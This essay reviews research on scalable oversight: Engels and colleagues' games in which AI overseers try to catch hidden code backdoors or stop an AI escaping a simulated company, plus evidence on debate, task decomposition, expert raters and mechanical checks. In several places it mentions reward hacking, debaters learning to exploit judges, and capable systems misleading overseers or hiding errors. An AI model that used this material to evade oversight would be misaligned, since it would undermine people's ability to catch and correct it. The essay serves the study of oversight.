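Skill at a particular game also depends on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with models' Chatbot Arena scores. They assume that game skill stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again when extra ability no longer helps. For example, a toddler loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw. The slope between the plateaus can differ for the two sides, so a gap of 400 points in general ability may produce a much larger or smaller gap in game skill.

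The researchers had AI models play four games, fitted these curves to the results and calculated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points more able:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AI models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
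| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other three figures, but it represents almost no oversight, because the judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by tossing a coin. The other three are close to the 9.1% that the plain Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap. This is partly a coincidence, because the games differ in which side they favour and in how much each side gains from general ability.

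The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when general abilities are equal, and general ability translates directly into skill at the game. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds half the time, while two 200-point steps each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, the single step succeeds 9.1% of the time and the two-step chain 5.8%. A chain therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading at equal ability.

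Engels and colleagues calculated the figures for a 400-point gap by extending their fitted lines, assuming that neither side reaches a plateau. They did not observe any game at that gap. Their 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a difference of 274 points.

### What games between AI models leave out

These games can show how an oversight method's rules reward ability on each side. In Debate, more able judges did better, but more able debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models wrote.

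The games don't measure how well people would oversee AI systems, since every overseer was an AI model. People have no Chatbot Arena score, and a single number would describe them badly, because they do well on some items that AI models fail and badly on others. Human errors also overlap less with an AI system's errors than another model's do, which could make people more useful overseers than their ability alone suggests. But people get tired and can't read a million lines of code. Their ability also stays roughly the same from one model release to the next, so in a chain of overseers they would directly judge only the weakest system.

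*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a direct reason not to use AI judges as stand-ins for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues gave people and AI models debates about the same claims, and accuracy rose for people but fell for several of the models. An experiment with only AI judges would have missed the human improvement.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Debate mainly addresses the judge's lack of knowledge and time. A debater can raise an objection the judge would never have thought of, and the judge has to examine only the points on which the debaters disagree.

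The time saved can be enormous in theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a debater who writes out every step of a long computation. The opponent either accepts it or points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits that the judge must read is at most

$$\log_2(\text{number of steps}) + 3$$

For a computation of a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Most of them just identify the disputed step.

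The proof assumes that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly represents human judgment as an oracle, which returns a fixed answer to each question. Debate requires fewer human judgments, but each one matters more. A real judge who gets the disputed step wrong 10% of the time could give the wrong verdict in 10% of debates, even with very little to read.

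Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement over three rounds. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one assigned answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

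The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the percentages imply that only 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 11. Judges who began at 41% accuracy would also move toward 50% if they guessed again, which could explain about half of the gain. The comparison with a single AI advocate is also uneven, because the judges who heard the single advocate began 10 points higher.

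Combining several people's verdicts after the debate improved accuracy. When verdicts were weighted by the judges' confidence, group accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion didn't help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after reading the debate. Confidence was a useful guide, since judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

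Without a debate, AI judges did much better than any of these groups. Five commercial models, given no instructions about what to believe, were right 85–93% of the time, probably because they knew many of the facts from training. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people correct their beliefs, but not that it lets them oversee a system that knows more than they do. To test that, researchers need questions that AI judges also get wrong, with reference labels from specialists. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

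Experiments with AI judges suggest that a critic is likely to help when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks its claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. Both conditions held in the three of five model pairings where criticism helped, and there it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without checking them. A single criticism worked about as well as a full debate.

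Human judges may behave in the same two ways. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, made individual people more accurate, but the people and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. Like the raters who copied AI suggestions, a person who accepts every criticism adds nothing to the critic's output.

Debate could also help when a model shapes its answers to win approval, because the opposing debater gains by exposing a misleading argument. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Wells and colleagues found that it improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Both experiments used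 AI feedback, so we don't know whether debaters trained with human judges would learn to exploit them.

### Breaking the task into smaller ones

Decomposition divides a task that a rater can't judge into parts that they can. It helps when raters don't have enough time or can't keep a long argument in mind. It can also reduce the knowledge each rater needs, since a statistician can check the statistics and a chemist the chemistry.

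When raters judge a conclusion in parts, the parts have to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a conclusion is right only if ten steps are all right, and a rater judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The rater will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, that rises to about 90%.

Some parts of a decomposed task may be no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree about that even after everything else is settled. According to the paper, decomposition is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but the parts shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. Suppose four experiments support the claim that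 a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all four mislead is 0.16% if their flaws are independent, but 20% if the risk comes entirely from one assumption they share.

Evidence from people is mixed. In the experiments on subtask delegation, splitting questions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With a standard record of the agent's actions, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster reviewers can cover more work, but they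 may check less carefully if they become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Experts, reference answers and mechanical checks

Experts supply knowledge that the usual raters lack, and hiring them can be worthwhile even if the budget then covers far fewer ratings. Suppose specialists could judge the hospital's complicated answers correctly but cost nine times as much as its usual raters. The usual extension of the N×S rule divides each product by the square root of the cost per rating. The budget for 100 ordinary ratings then covers 55 ordinary ratings of routine answers and 5 specialist ratings of complicated ones. The smaller sample increases the standard error to 3.2 points, but using specialists removes the 4-point bias, so the typical total error falls from about 4.5 points to 3.2.

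Even specialists make mistakes, as they did in the *DeepFact* study on claims in their own fields. Hiring experts raises the limit of what human raters can judge, but only once, while AI systems keep improving.

A reference answer also gives judges knowledge they lack, as long as somebody can write a correct one. The best 2026 evidence with human judges is the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, in which non-experts with a scoring guide graded technical biology answers fairly accurately. The study had no group without the guide, so it doesn't show how much the guide helped.

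Mechanical checks, such as running a program or using a proof checker, save time and don't depend on whether an answer sounds convincing. But they cover only what someone has specified, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests leave out. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that automatic scores for open-ended work are still stand-ins for what the developer wants, and that training can exploit the difference.

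People can also use mechanical checks badly. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run their own tests but still accepted many wrong programs. They might have used their time better by reviewing a large set of automatically generated tests for missing cases. Researchers could test this by giving one group of people only the program and another group the program with such tests, then counting the errors each group finds as the problems get harder.

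### Values and correctness

There is a good case for keeping people in charge of an AI system's goals even when they can't check its work. A patient can't verify a surgeon's technique but can decide whether a longer life is worth a painful recovery. The right choice depends partly on what the patient wants, so greater medical knowledge doesn't entitle the surgeon to make it. Similarly, a city's residents can decide how much extra travel time they would accept to prevent road deaths, though few could check a traffic simulation.

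Yang and colleagues describe a division of labour for training in which people judge fewer individual outputs as AI systems produce more work than people can judge, while human intentions remain in the objectives, safety constraints and independent audits. Xu and colleagues argue that human judgment remains important where the truth is contested or undefined, although they note that people may struggle with complex or misleading outputs there too.

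AI judges are also a poor substitute for asking people what they think. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 AI judges with large groups of people who had labelled the same items in three language tasks. The people often disagreed, and the study tested how well the AI judges matched the full mix of their answers. Together, the 32 judges did only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The researchers estimate that adding more judges like these, however many, would not raise this above four. A developer who wants to know how opinion is divided may learn more from a few extra people than from dozens of AI judges.

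An obvious objection is that choosing a goal does nothing to detect errors in pursuing it. Residents may agree that the city should put safety first, and an AI system may still recommend a junction design that causes more crashes because its simulation was wrong. Nobody could detect that error from the residents' preferences. If the system is deliberately misleading them, knowing exactly what they want may even help it write a more persuasive report.

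Ratings of finished outputs mix values with beliefs about facts. A resident who picks traffic plan A over plan B may care more about safety, or may believe a false claim that plan A is safer. In the second case, training on that choice rewards the false claim. Developers could avoid some of this by asking people about outcomes, such as whether they would accept two extra minutes of travel to prevent one death a year, and separately testing which plan achieves the outcome they prefer.

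That separation is only partial, because someone still has to check that the system has understood what people want. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers an AI mediator that combines 1,000 opinions into one statement. Every opinion comes from a person, but no participant can easily tell whether the statement reflects all 1,000 or includes opinions that nobody expressed. Each participant could check how the mediator had recorded their own view, which requires no expertise. They would still need another way to check that it had combined the 1,000 records fairly.

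People who set goals for an AI system also need a separate method for finding its errors. A developer can test that method by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. The test is most informative for errors that people know how to create, but a system more capable than its overseers may make or hide mistakes in ways that nobody thought to include in the test.
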